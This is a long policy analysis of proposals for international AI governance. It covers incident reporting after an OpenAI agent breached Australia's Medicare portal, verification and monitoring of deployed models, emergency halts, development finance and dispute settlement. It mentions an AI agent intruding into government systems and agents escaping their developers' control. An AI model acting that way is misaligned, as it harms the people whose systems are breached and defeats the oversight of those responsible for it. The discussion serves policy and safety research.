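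The case would have been reportable under the health model's four questions. The harm was minor, but the event was unusual and had already crossed a border. The nuclear convention's threshold would have been harder to meet because it depends on how significant the effects are for another country. But the convention is clearer about who has to report. The health rules concern events in a country's own territory, and it is hard to say whether this one happened in the United States or Australia. The nuclear rules cover activities by companies under a state's jurisdiction, which points to the United States, and they allow the reporting state to warn the affected country directly. A good rule for AI would combine the health threshold with the nuclear convention's direct warning.

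Australia would also have missed the health regulations' two-day deadline for assessment. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. They began checking it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, about four days after finding the email. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Under the health regulations, each country keeps a contact point that other countries can reach at any hour. A similar list of contacts for AI incidents would cost little, and governments could set it up without a treaty.

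In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia's procedures suited malicious attacks but not an unfamiliar incident of this type. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

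In November the Australian government promised a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the planned requirements also include risk assessments and security controls during development. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

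Australia can therefore act without the UN, and probably sooner. It is a rich market and a close US ally, and its prime minister could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive. A small country might have received no apology and would have little power to punish a foreign developer. Small countries would gain most from an international duty to warn, which is the best argument for the UN plan from this case.

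### What an outside body could check

Slow detection and poor judgement caused the delays in the Medicare case. A developer or government might also hide an incident, so an agreement would need verification, meaning checks that do not depend on a party's word.

Inspectors could start by using the number of chips at a site, and how long they had been running, to work out the largest model that the owner might have trained there. California's law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second in training, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A cluster of 100,000 such chips therefore performs about 4 × 10^19 calculations a second and would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it would take 290 days.

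Counting chips would help to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. But inspectors could not tell from the count whether the owner used the chips to train a new model or to serve customers. Developers can also make a model more capable without exceeding the limit. So inspectors would also need to see the work itself.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check work that uses thousands of advanced chips without exposing all its details. It describes six approaches, of which one relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Combining approaches would make cheating harder, since a government that altered the chips might still fail to keep every employee quiet. The researchers think states could eventually verify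 compliance this way, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

Whistleblowers could start reporting before new hardware was ready, but they would be more useful in some countries than in others. An engineer who reported a secret project to the UN would take a serious personal risk in any country, and a greater one where the government controlled the courts and the press.

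Inspectors would also need to check that the model a developer deploys is the one they tested. The developer could give them a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code calculated from its files that would change if the files did, without handing over the model itself. But the inspectors would still need to know that the computers serving customers were running those same files, and not a version without the safeguards.

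Searching for incidents would be harder still, because dangerous runs are rare. If a developer recorded a billion runs and ten of them included a break-in, inspectors who checked a million runs at random would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. They would have to search all the records automatically, and would probably need the developer's tools and staff. For incidents like the Medicare breach, inspectors could usefully check that the developer's own monitoring worked, for example by planting fake break-ins in the records and counting how many it found.

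Companies have several reasons to refuse this much access. Training records can reveal commercial secrets, each outsider with access to a model adds to the risk of theft, and a documented incident can lead to a lawsuit. Governments worry about military secrets. A rival that learned where a country kept its best chips and what its models could do would know what to attack or copy.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage, and that for many weapons no arrangement meets both conditions. AI is a hard case because the same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces. Agreement would be more likely if devices could confirm one fact, such as the size of a training run, while hiding everything else. Research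 on such devices deserves funding now, even though no treaty is close.

### What China's own framework covers

Two months before the experts presented their report, a Chinese group published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. China's national computer emergency team, one of the World Internet Conference's founders, led the work under the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework guides developers, users and regulators in China but has no legal force of its own.

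The framework divides risks into those from the technology, those from its use and the wider effects on society. It suggests grading a risk by how capable the system is and where and how widely people use it. It also covers help with weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. The World Internet Conference experts cite the framework, and their first proposal on catastrophic risk, a set of principles for trustworthy AI, is similar to it.

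The two texts therefore agree about many of the dangers but differ about who should have power over them. Under the framework, Chinese companies manage their own risks and Chinese authorities supervise them. The framework lacks three things that the experts would add: a role for foreign testers, a duty to warn other governments about an incident in a Chinese laboratory, and an international body that could stop work there.

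Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour, and most other network operators to do so within four hours. The government thus accepts that companies can report quickly and that the state may compel them to do so, but it has not accepted a duty to pass the reports on to anyone else.

### Who could order a halt

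The experts model emergency action, the strongest power they propose, on the committee that advises the head of WHO under the International Health Regulations. Even when the head of WHO declares an emergency, the recommendations to governments are not binding, as many governments' slow response to COVID-19 showed.

A government could order a halt at home if its law allowed, but its interests differ from the world's. Let *p* be the probability that a project causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss to the whole world and *C* the cost of stopping. The world gains from a halt if *pL* exceeds *C*. If the home country would suffer a share *s* of the loss but pay the whole cost, it gains only if *psL* exceeds *C*. Suppose a halt costs $10 billion, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the home country would bear a fifth of the loss. The world should then stop the project if the risk is above 0.1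 per cent, but the home government would wait until the risk passed 0.5 per cent.

Other countries have the opposite bias. They would lose little from the halt and might welcome the damage to a competitor, so they could vote to stop a project over a very small risk. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a majority in the General Assembly. A small technical committee with members from both AI powers and from other countries would be a better judge, as long as its members did not take instructions from their governments.

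The evidence would usually be incomplete. A committee might have a test result showing that a model could help make a weapon, records of agents that had escaped their developer's control, or a warning from an intelligence service that would not reveal its source. The Medicare case suggests that evidence could also arrive late, since OpenAI took weeks to find one intrusion in its own records. Developers would have to preserve such records and hand them over within hours. The committee could then recommend a short pause, perhaps for 72 hours, while experts checked the evidence. A short pause needs less proof than an indefinite ban because a mistaken one does less harm.

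Neither the United States nor China would be likely to obey an order it opposed, and either could veto a binding order in the Security Council. The United States has refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. China has supported more UN involvement, but an order to close a Chinese laboratory would be interference in its internal affairs by almost any definition.

Both governments might still stop a project if they believed the danger was real and the other side would stop too. Chinese regulators can act quickly against a company. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it sold shares in New York. An American president would need authority under domestic law to halt a project, and the company could challenge the order in court.

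The experts mention one small precedent for agreement between the two powers. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, and neither can check that the other complies, but they reached the agreement directly, without a UN body. An emergency agreement could begin similarly, with a direct line between the two governments and a promise to answer urgent questions about a named project. The UN platform could then add other countries, collect evidence and publish warnings.

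Even a willing government might be unable to stop a model. It can order a company to end a training run or switch off an online service, though hospitals and other users that depend on the service would need a replacement. But once a developer has published a model's files for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy. Chinese companies release many of the leading open models. The last reliable chance to intervene with such models is before publication, so the experts' emergency procedure would need a safety review at that point.

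## Access to AI, capacity-building and finance for developing countries

Many governments lack the means to carry out the safety measures that the World Internet Conference experts propose. A ministry without engineers cannot tell whether a foreign safety certificate suits local hospitals, and it may never notice that an AI agent has broken into its servers. The experts therefore treat unequal access to AI as a governance problem as well as an injustice.

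The experts argue that countries with advanced AI industries worry about competition and security, while most developing countries want affordable technology, trained people and uses that suit local needs. Developing countries also have little say over standards that they later pay to meet. On safety, the experts argue that weak regulation in one country could put every other country at risk. They call this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave.

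This gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay, but it applies only to some risks. Nobody can train a frontier model in a country without a large data centre, however weak its laws are. Weak regulation there matters mainly because criminals can operate from the country or because its banks and hospitals are easy targets.

Testing in local languages is a clearer example of capacity-building that helps everyone. The UN's Scientific Panel stressed its value in a November 2026 brief, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer in California is unlikely to find these faults without testers who speak those languages.

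### The size of the gap

The experts' figures for private investment in AI in 2024 are ten times too small. They cite Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) for $10.91 billion in the United States and $930 million in China, but the report gives $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion. Both pairs of figures give a US-to-China ratio of nearly 12 to 1, so the error was probably a slip in converting from the Chinese unit of a hundred million. The ratio had grown to 23 to 1 in the next year's index, according to the United Nations University, although the Chinese total probably leaves out much state-backed investment.

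Whether or not it is correct, a comparison of the United States with China is of little relevance to Kenya or Bolivia. The experts' figures on computing power are more relevant. They report that the global North has 75 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers and Africa less than 1 per cent, and that AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as rich ones, relative to income. This price gap mostly reflects poverty, and freer trade in chips would barely narrow it, because the price in dollars is similar everywhere. A $2,000 graphics card costs two weeks' average income in a country where people earn $50,000 a year, and a full year's income where they earn $2,000.

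On skills, the experts cite several international rankings but give no numbers. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, provides one rough measure. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Many governments that have a strategy lack a plan to carry it out.

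### Resolution 78/311

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote. China proposed it and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The United States supported it, as China had supported an American resolution on safe AI that March. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that most people, especially in developing countries, did not yet have real access to AI.

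The Assembly made these requests, among others:

- Developed countries, and "developing countries in a position to do so", should offer training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".
- Governments and others should increase finance and technical help.
- The international community should promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for safe AI.
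- Governments should consider both the benefits and the risks of open-source AI.
- UN agencies should give countries tailored help within their existing resources.

The resolution's wording helps to explain why the Assembly adopted it by consensus. It set no amounts or deadlines and excluded military AI. The phrase "mutually agreed terms" lets the owner of a technology refuse to share it or charge for it. Chinese officials can cite the phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment against American export controls, while American officials can answer that it covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The Assembly also supported a central role for the UN in development cooperation, which is much less than a central role in governing AI.

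### Pledges and delivery

In September 2024 China and Zambia hosted the *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, which UN Web TV recorded. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a capacity-building plan there that promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. China and Zambia then launched the Group of Friends that later spoke at the Geneva Dialogue. At the UN, a group of friends consists of states that informally coordinate their positions. It can publicise offers of help but has no budget.

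Xi Jinping made larger promises in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). He said China would provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. It would also set up AI application centres with six regional and political groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

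If China divided the training places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each country would get about seven a year. That could make a difference to a small regulator, but it would not create an AI workforce. Xinhua does not report how long the courses last, how much China will spend, or how many people it has trained since 2024. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell how much the programme adds to what existed before.

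The UN has made some progress with its own network of training centres. By February 2026, 14 countries, including Brazil, China, India and Kenya, had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports more than 20 by July. But a government can nominate a centre that already exists, so the count does not measure new training.

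### Who would pay

The WIC experts suggest special AI funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, AI bonds, debt relief linked to results, and joint public-private investment in computing centres. They cite Guterres's finance report for these ideas, which it covers in much more detail.

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have very little AI expertise, unreliable electricity and usually no AI strategy, while those in tier 4 develop their own large models. Private investors rarely lend to the lowest two tiers because the likely returns are too small for the risk. He therefore proposes a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, to give countries in tier 0 a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. He aims to move a group of them up a tier within two to four years. Shared among all 92 countries that the UN considers vulnerable,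 the initial money would be about $11 million to $33 million each.

Besides ordinary donations, technology companies could give the fund between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. Guterres compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is only about $130 million a year. Passengers in participating countries had to pay the charge, so a voluntary scheme would probably struggle to raise as much.

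AI bonds would copy the vaccine bonds that nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in the scheme's first five years. Donor governments make binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds backed by those promises, so the money is available at once. If donors promised $100 million a year for 15 years, or $1.5 billion in total, the bonds would raise about $1.1 billion today at 4 per cent interest. Guterres recommends such bonds for data centres, but AI chips can be out of date within about five years, so donors could spend another decade paying for obsolete equipment. Bonds seem better suited to power supplies, buildings and university programmes.

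In a debt swap, a creditor cancels a payment and the debtor spends the same amount on AI. If a government owes $50 million this year, it can put that money into training instead. But a swap frees no money for a government that has already stopped paying its debts. The WIC experts propose giving relief to countries that meet set targets, so a poor government might have to find the money before it got any help. China could try debt swaps without waiting for the UN, since it is the largest single government lender to developing countries.

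Paying for results also requires a good way to measure them. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, Guterres's main model, has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and can count the patients it helps to treat. The results of AI training are harder to measure. Guterres writes that over 87 per cent of graduates from a German course for officials "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A national strategy is the work of a whole government, so this figure is a poor measure of what each graduate achieved.

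Guterres has found it easier to set targets than to raise money. On its page for *Objective 5.9*, the UN marks the finance milestone of the Global Digital Compact as completed because he submitted his report. In New Delhi in February 2026, he named a target of $3 billion for a fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to UN News (2026). That is less than 3 per cent of American private investment in AI in 2024. In July he was about to present recommendations for the fund. It was still a proposal at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, five weeks before the end of his term.

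Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Barbados summit ended with an appeal for more investment in developing countries, and that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Guterres also asked states to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, including support for countries that need help to apply it. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, explains the impatience with further requests like these in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which calls for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes".

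Larger sums have been announced, such as a $60 billion African AI fund at a 2025 summit in Rwanda, but Guterres warned that several such announcements came without an identified source of money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from any of the recent schemes.

### Technology transfer and training

The WIC experts want a "controllable and secure" system to move algorithms, computing power and data to countries that are behind in AI. Their model is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, whose Article 66.2 requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. The companies can still decline, and the least developed countries have complained for years that they receive little technology.

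The same problem would arise with AI because private companies own most of the valuable models and chip designs. Governments can more easily share what they control, such as time on public computers, official data and teachers. They can also share complete systems, as China plans to do with weather warnings. This counts as a transfer of technology if local forecasters can run, maintain and correct the system themselves, but it is a service if they must call China whenever the system fails.

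The experts reasonably criticise existing training as too short and fragmented to keep up with the technology. They want permanent programmes in technical skills, regulation, standards and risk management. A few days in Shanghai would not be enough. A regulator might instead spend six months with an experienced testing team, return home with access to the same tools, and take a refresher course each year. Governments also need to keep the people they train, since AI companies abroad can pay much more. Guterres suggests incentives for graduates to stay and for experts who have emigrated to teach in their home countries.

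### Would China count as a developing country?

The experts want each country's duties to depend on its development, technological capacity and ability to govern. They cite the UN climate convention of 1992, in which states accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities". Rich countries had produced most past emissions and had more money to act, so they took on heavier duties. The convention listed these countries by name, and only listed countries had binding emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

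The fixed list caused conflict. China was not on it and had no limit, although it became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide about ten years later. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any agreement that bound rich countries but not developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own emissions target. Developed countries must still provide finance, while others may contribute voluntarily.

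A fixed list of developing countries would cause an even sharper dispute over AI. China calls itself a developing country, and its average income is about a sixth of America's. In September 2025 it said it would no longer seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization talks, but it kept its developing-country status. Yet China is second only to the United States in AI computing power and in the number of notable models it produces.

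The WIC experts do not classify China, but they want "technologically leading developers" to be responsible for assessing and governing frontier models. That would include Chinese laboratories, whatever China's average income. Governments could avoid arguing over a single label by giving each duty its own test, for example:

| Duty or benefit | Test | United States | China | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
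| Assess frontier models | Has developers above a set level of computing power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warn others about incidents | Has joined the agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay into a fund | Average income | Required | Voluntary | No |
| Receive finance | Lacks basic AI capacity | No | No | Yes |

Resolution 78/311 already includes a version of this. Its phrase "developing countries in a position to do so" lets China act as a donor while keeping its developing-country status.

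Lighter duties for poorer countries could also create the weak point that the experts compare to a weak stave in a barrel. A developer might train its model in a country with few requirements, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax rules. Safety duties should therefore apply to a model wherever its developer trains it. Poorer governments could still get more time to report, simpler forms and help with the cost.

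### The dispute over export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. American officials argue that such chips help China modernise its armed forces and carry out mass surveillance. Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to hold back a competitor. In his July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The WIC experts argue that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may make the United States lose its advantage.

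For this argument the experts cite research on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, six months before the experts presented their report. It is still the best test of their claim about fair access, because it would have restricted chip exports to more than a hundred countries, including most developing ones. However, it exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, which would cost about $50 million at roughly $30,000 each. Most universities and health ministries in poor countries could not pay that much, so price would usually have limited their purchases before the rule did.

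The controls matter much more to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money. China still ranks second in notable models, so the controls have probably slowed its developers but not stopped them. They also do nothing about risks from American laboratories, such as the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a policy based purely on danger.

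Export controls could also make a future safety agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could use chips to monitor AI partly because so few companies make them, but the controls give China a strong reason to build a separate chip industry. American officials could answer that without the controls they would have little to offer China in return for inspections. A trade of chips for inspections would resemble the nuclear bargain, and it would be most valuable while China still needs the chips.

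### Access through open Chinese models

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so users can adapt the models and run them without paying for each use. In his finance report, Guterres argues that this saves local developers much of the time and cost of building their own models. According to Xinhua, Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. The number of users must be smaller, since this figure exceeds the world's population, and automated systems may download the same model many times.

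Open models reduce one important form of dependence, reliance on a foreign company to run the model. A clinic in Nairobi that runs an open model on its own computer can keep patient records in the building, and no foreign company can switch the model off. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants frontier AI to be sold only on condition that buyers can cut off a model in an emergency. A country that runs its own copy can already do this, whereas users of an online service also depend on the supplier.

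Other forms of dependence remain. Civil society groups quoted by the Third World Network note that even open models often rely on privately owned systems for hosting and distribution, and they want a global public computing facility. The clinic would also depend on Chinese developers for improved versions, who could stop releasing them. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and some Chinese models avoid or slant political subjects, which is a much bigger problem for teaching history than for reading X-rays.

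The Scientific Panel has warned that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, according to The Next Web (2026). Open-weight models can be inspected, but only by countries with people who know how to do it, so their availability increases the need for training.

### Wider access and dangerous capabilities

Users can remove the safeguards from an open model with modest further training. The WIC experts want international rules for open-source algorithms and easier access to those algorithms for developing countries, but they do not explain which models should spread.

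Basic computing capacity raises few of these concerns. Suppose a country received $33 million from the proposed fund and spent half on Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each. It could buy 550 chips. At typical efficiency, they would take about 14 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 calculations. Newer chips would shorten the time, but the country would still be far from the frontier.

By contrast, a single shared pool funded with the whole $3 billion on the same terms would contain 50,000 chips and could reach the threshold in about 58 days. A pool that large would need managers who checked the purpose of each big job and required a safety review before a frontier training run.

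The main conflict is over the most capable open models, since a developer in Kenya can do a great deal with last year's. If a company publishes a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, attackers get it too, and countries with the weakest defences may suffer most. The company could first give remote access to approved testers and security teams in many countries, and publish the weights only after they had tested the model and repaired the flaws it found. Developing countries would have more reason to accept the delay if their own experts were among the testers and the same rule applied to American and Chinese companies.

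## Consent, compliance and disputes

Safety reviews, warnings to other countries and payments into a fund would work only if governments joined an agreement and kept to it. The World Internet Conference experts propose five measures to achieve this and cite the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a model for all of them.

| Device | Models | What the models can do to an unwilling government |
|---|---|---|
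| Equal consultation | WTO negotiations, climate convention | Nothing, since decisions normally need consensus |
| Hearings on major decisions | Universal Periodic Review, WTO Trade Policy Review | Ask questions |
| Reviews of compliance | Trade Policy Review, nuclear agency | Publish criticism or, in nuclear cases, refer it to the Security Council |
| A public record that raises the cost of leaving | Trade Policy Review, nuclear agency | The same |
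| Binding arbitration | WTO dispute settlement, a set of shipping rules | Authorise trade retaliation |

### Equal consultation and hearings

Consultation among equals tends to be slow. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus. WTO members also work by consensus, and the trade talks they began in Doha in 2001 never reached a general agreement. To make progress, the WTO's director-general often invites 20 to 40 delegations to negotiate in "green room" meetings, and the other members see the result later. So the experts' own model of equal consultation relies on small groups much like those they criticise.

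The General Assembly can avoid such deadlock by voting, but a rule that both the United States and China opposed could pass easily and still have no effect on their laboratories.

The experts also want a hearing mechanism for "multilateral review and supervision" of how international bodies reach major decisions. They hope this will prevent a loss of trust when a few countries push a decision through. They do not say whether the hearings would be public, who could speak or whether a hearing could stop a decision. Their two models fit poorly because both examine what a government does at home, not how an international body makes decisions.

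Aviation offers a closer model. The International Civil Aviation Organization sends draft standards to its members for comment. Its council needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a standard, which fails if most members then register their disapproval. An AI platform could publish each draft testing standard, give governments, developers and the public three months to respond, and explain in writing why it rejected any serious objection. A regulator in Nigeria might show, for example, that a test would cost more than a local company earned from its model. This procedure would not require a treaty. In an emergency, the platform would have to take comments after making its decision.

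### Reviews of what governments do

The WTO's Trade Policy Review covers the four largest traders, counting the EU as one, every three years, the next 16 every five years and most others every seven. The government under review and the WTO's staff each write a report. Other members send written questions and discuss both reports in Geneva.

The staff report provides a check on the official statements in this review. In 2024 the WTO's staff wrote that they could not get a clear picture of China's support for industries such as steel and electric vehicles because the government had disclosed too little. An AI review would need a similar independent report, since a government could otherwise describe its safety laws and leave out how its laboratories behaved.

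However, under the WTO's rules, the review is not a basis for enforcing obligations or settling disputes, although the experts cite it as a way to strengthen enforcement. Governments can answer questions fairly openly when their answers have no legal consequences. If an AI review could lead to penalties, they would probably send lawyers and disclose less, so the platform would do better to keep its reviews separate from its rulings.

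The WTO's timetable for reviewing trade policies is a more useful precedent. Its members are formally equal, but the largest traders accept more frequent reviews because their policies affect everyone else. Similarly, the United States and China could face an AI review every year and most countries one every five years. The WTO's three-year interval for its largest traders would be too long for the leading AI powers, given how quickly AI improves.

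The Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members question each other about human rights, adds evidence from outsiders. Besides the government's own report, the reviewers receive summaries of UN findings and of submissions from civil society and other groups. At China's review in January 2024, about 160 governments had up to 45 seconds each to speak, which is enough time to ask one question about a laboratory but not to follow up on an evasive answer. China accepted 290 of the 428 recommendations it received (68 per cent) and rejected 98. A government can achieve a high acceptance rate by accepting vague recommendations and refusing those that would change its conduct.

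An AI review could combine a staff report, as in the WTO's reviews, with outside submissions, as in the human rights review. It would still depend on states attending, and the United States faced no formal penalty when it stayed away from its own human rights review.

### The cost of leaving

The experts want to discourage "arbitrary withdrawal" through continuous assessments linked to a country's international reputation. Recent American policy suggests that this would not restrain the United States, the country they most need. In January 2026 it finished leaving the World Health Organization and announced that it would leave 66 other international organisations, including the climate convention and the UN's climate panel, both of which the experts use as models. The Trump administration expected criticism and presented the withdrawals as an achievement.

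Signatures are easy to count, but relying on them also risks measuring the wrong thing, because a government can sign declarations on AI safety and never test a model. As evidence of unequal participation, the experts cite an index from a project led by Zeng Yi, in which only six of 40 countries had signed all five of the main international declarations.

A bad reputation has more effect when it costs a country money. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Banks are more suspicious of customers from those countries, which raises the cost of doing business there. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it. An AI platform could publish a similar list, and hospitals or banks elsewhere could refuse AI systems from countries on it. But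 the task force has only about 40 members and judges many countries that have no vote in it, which conflicts with the equality on which the experts base their plan. The method would also work far less well against the United States, because many countries would find its AI products hard to replace.

### What happened to the WTO's binding rulings

The experts propose "binding channels for dispute resolution among governments, enterprises, research institutions, and the public". Their main model, WTO dispute settlement, was for two decades the most effective court-like system among governments. It works in stages:

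1. The complaining government asks the other for talks, which normally last up to 60 days.
2. If they fail, a panel of three experts hears the case and issues a report.
3. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body.
4. The final report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.
5. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, up to the value of the harm.

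The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven members and needs three for each case. The United States began blocking appointments because it believed the body had exceeded its powers, ignored deadlines and treated its own rulings as precedents. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear any appeal. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal "into the void", which prevents the panel's report from becoming binding. The EU, China and other WTO members set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020. By 2025 it covered more than 50 WTO members, but not the United States or India.

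An AI tribunal could fail in the same way if one government could block the appointment of judges. The platform could reduce this risk by letting a majority appoint them, or by letting a neutral official fill any seat that stayed empty for three months. But a government that disliked the tribunal could still ignore it or leave.

National security claims would cause even more trouble, because governments can make them in almost any AI dispute. In December 2022 a WTO panel ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in a case that China had brought. The United States answered that no WTO panel could review its security decisions, and the next month it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which was not functioning and could not hear the case. China also complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American controls on chip exports. The United States again said that security was not a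 matter for the WTO, and the complaint has produced no ruling.

The WTO's remedy also suits AI badly. A losing government has to change its policy but owes nothing for past harm. Panels usually take more than a year to rule, and a government that had failed to warn its neighbours about a dangerous model might have nothing left to change by then. Retaliation also does little for small countries. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005 and later got permission to retaliate by $21 million a year, but the United States still did not comply. To help countries of that size, an AI agreement would need to provide compensation for past harm.

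### Who could bring a case

In promising binding channels to everyone, the experts combine several kinds of dispute that have very different legal foundations.

| Dispute | Existing basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company against company | Arbitration clauses in contracts | People outside the contract have no claim |
| Government against government | Treaties such as the WTO agreements | The loser may refuse to comply |
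| Company against government | Investment treaties | Companies can attack safety rules |
| Person against government | Some human rights treaties | The United States and China stay out of the UN's complaint procedures |

Disputes between companies would be the easiest to settle. Courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 convention. The experts also cite the York–Antwerp Rules, which shipping companies adopt through their contracts. Suppose a ship worth $40 million carries cargo worth $60 million, and the captain throws $5 million of cargo overboard to save the rest. Every owner loses 5 per cent of the value they had at risk, so the shipowner pays $2 million and the cargo owners bear $3 million between them. AI companies could agree by contract, without the UN, to share the cost of an emergency shutdown in the same way.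 If a provider switched off a model to stop an attack from spreading, the customers it protected would help compensate those who lost an essential service.

Cases by companies against governments deserve more caution than the experts show. In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris used an investment treaty to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packets. The tribunal dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, but not until 2015, after costly litigation. An AI developer could challenge a country that banned its model as unsafe, and a poor government might withdraw the ban to avoid the expense. Any arbitration open to companies should therefore exclude safety measures that apply equally to foreign and domestic products.

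Allowing individuals to take their own government to binding arbitration would be a radical change. Neither the United States nor China lets people under its authority complain to the committees that monitor the UN's human rights treaties, and those committees cannot issue enforceable judgments. The experts give no reason why governments would accept stronger enforcement for AI than they have for torture or unfair trials.

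### Companies and civil society

The experts would give companies duties but no votes, except in arbitration. Companies would have to disclose the technical characteristics and likely effects of their systems and accept safety audits. Researchers would test the systems independently, and civil society would express public values and provide outside supervision. The experts warn that large companies could otherwise weaken regulation or capture the regulators.

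In consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first and nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing and meeting summary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. A platform that heard only governments would probably pay less attention to dangerous models. This is a practical reason to give researchers and civil society a formal right to submit evidence and propose topics, even if only governments vote.

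Companies already have easier access to the UN than most citizens' groups. In July 2026 ITU's secretary-general helped launch a commission on access to AI, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission may help connect poor countries, but a supplier of AI chips should not also help decide whether chip users need closer supervision. The platform could take technical evidence from companies but exclude them from decisions about their own products.

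Audits require a decision about who sees the results. Participants in the Brookings meeting suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell official bodies and evaluators. For example, the public could learn that a model had failed a test on biological weapons, but not how. Outside supervision would still be uneven, because activists and journalists can work more freely in some countries than in others. In China, foreign non-governmental organisations have had to register with the police since 2017, so an independent group would struggle to investigate a Chinese laboratory.

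### Can sovereign states accept outside rulings?

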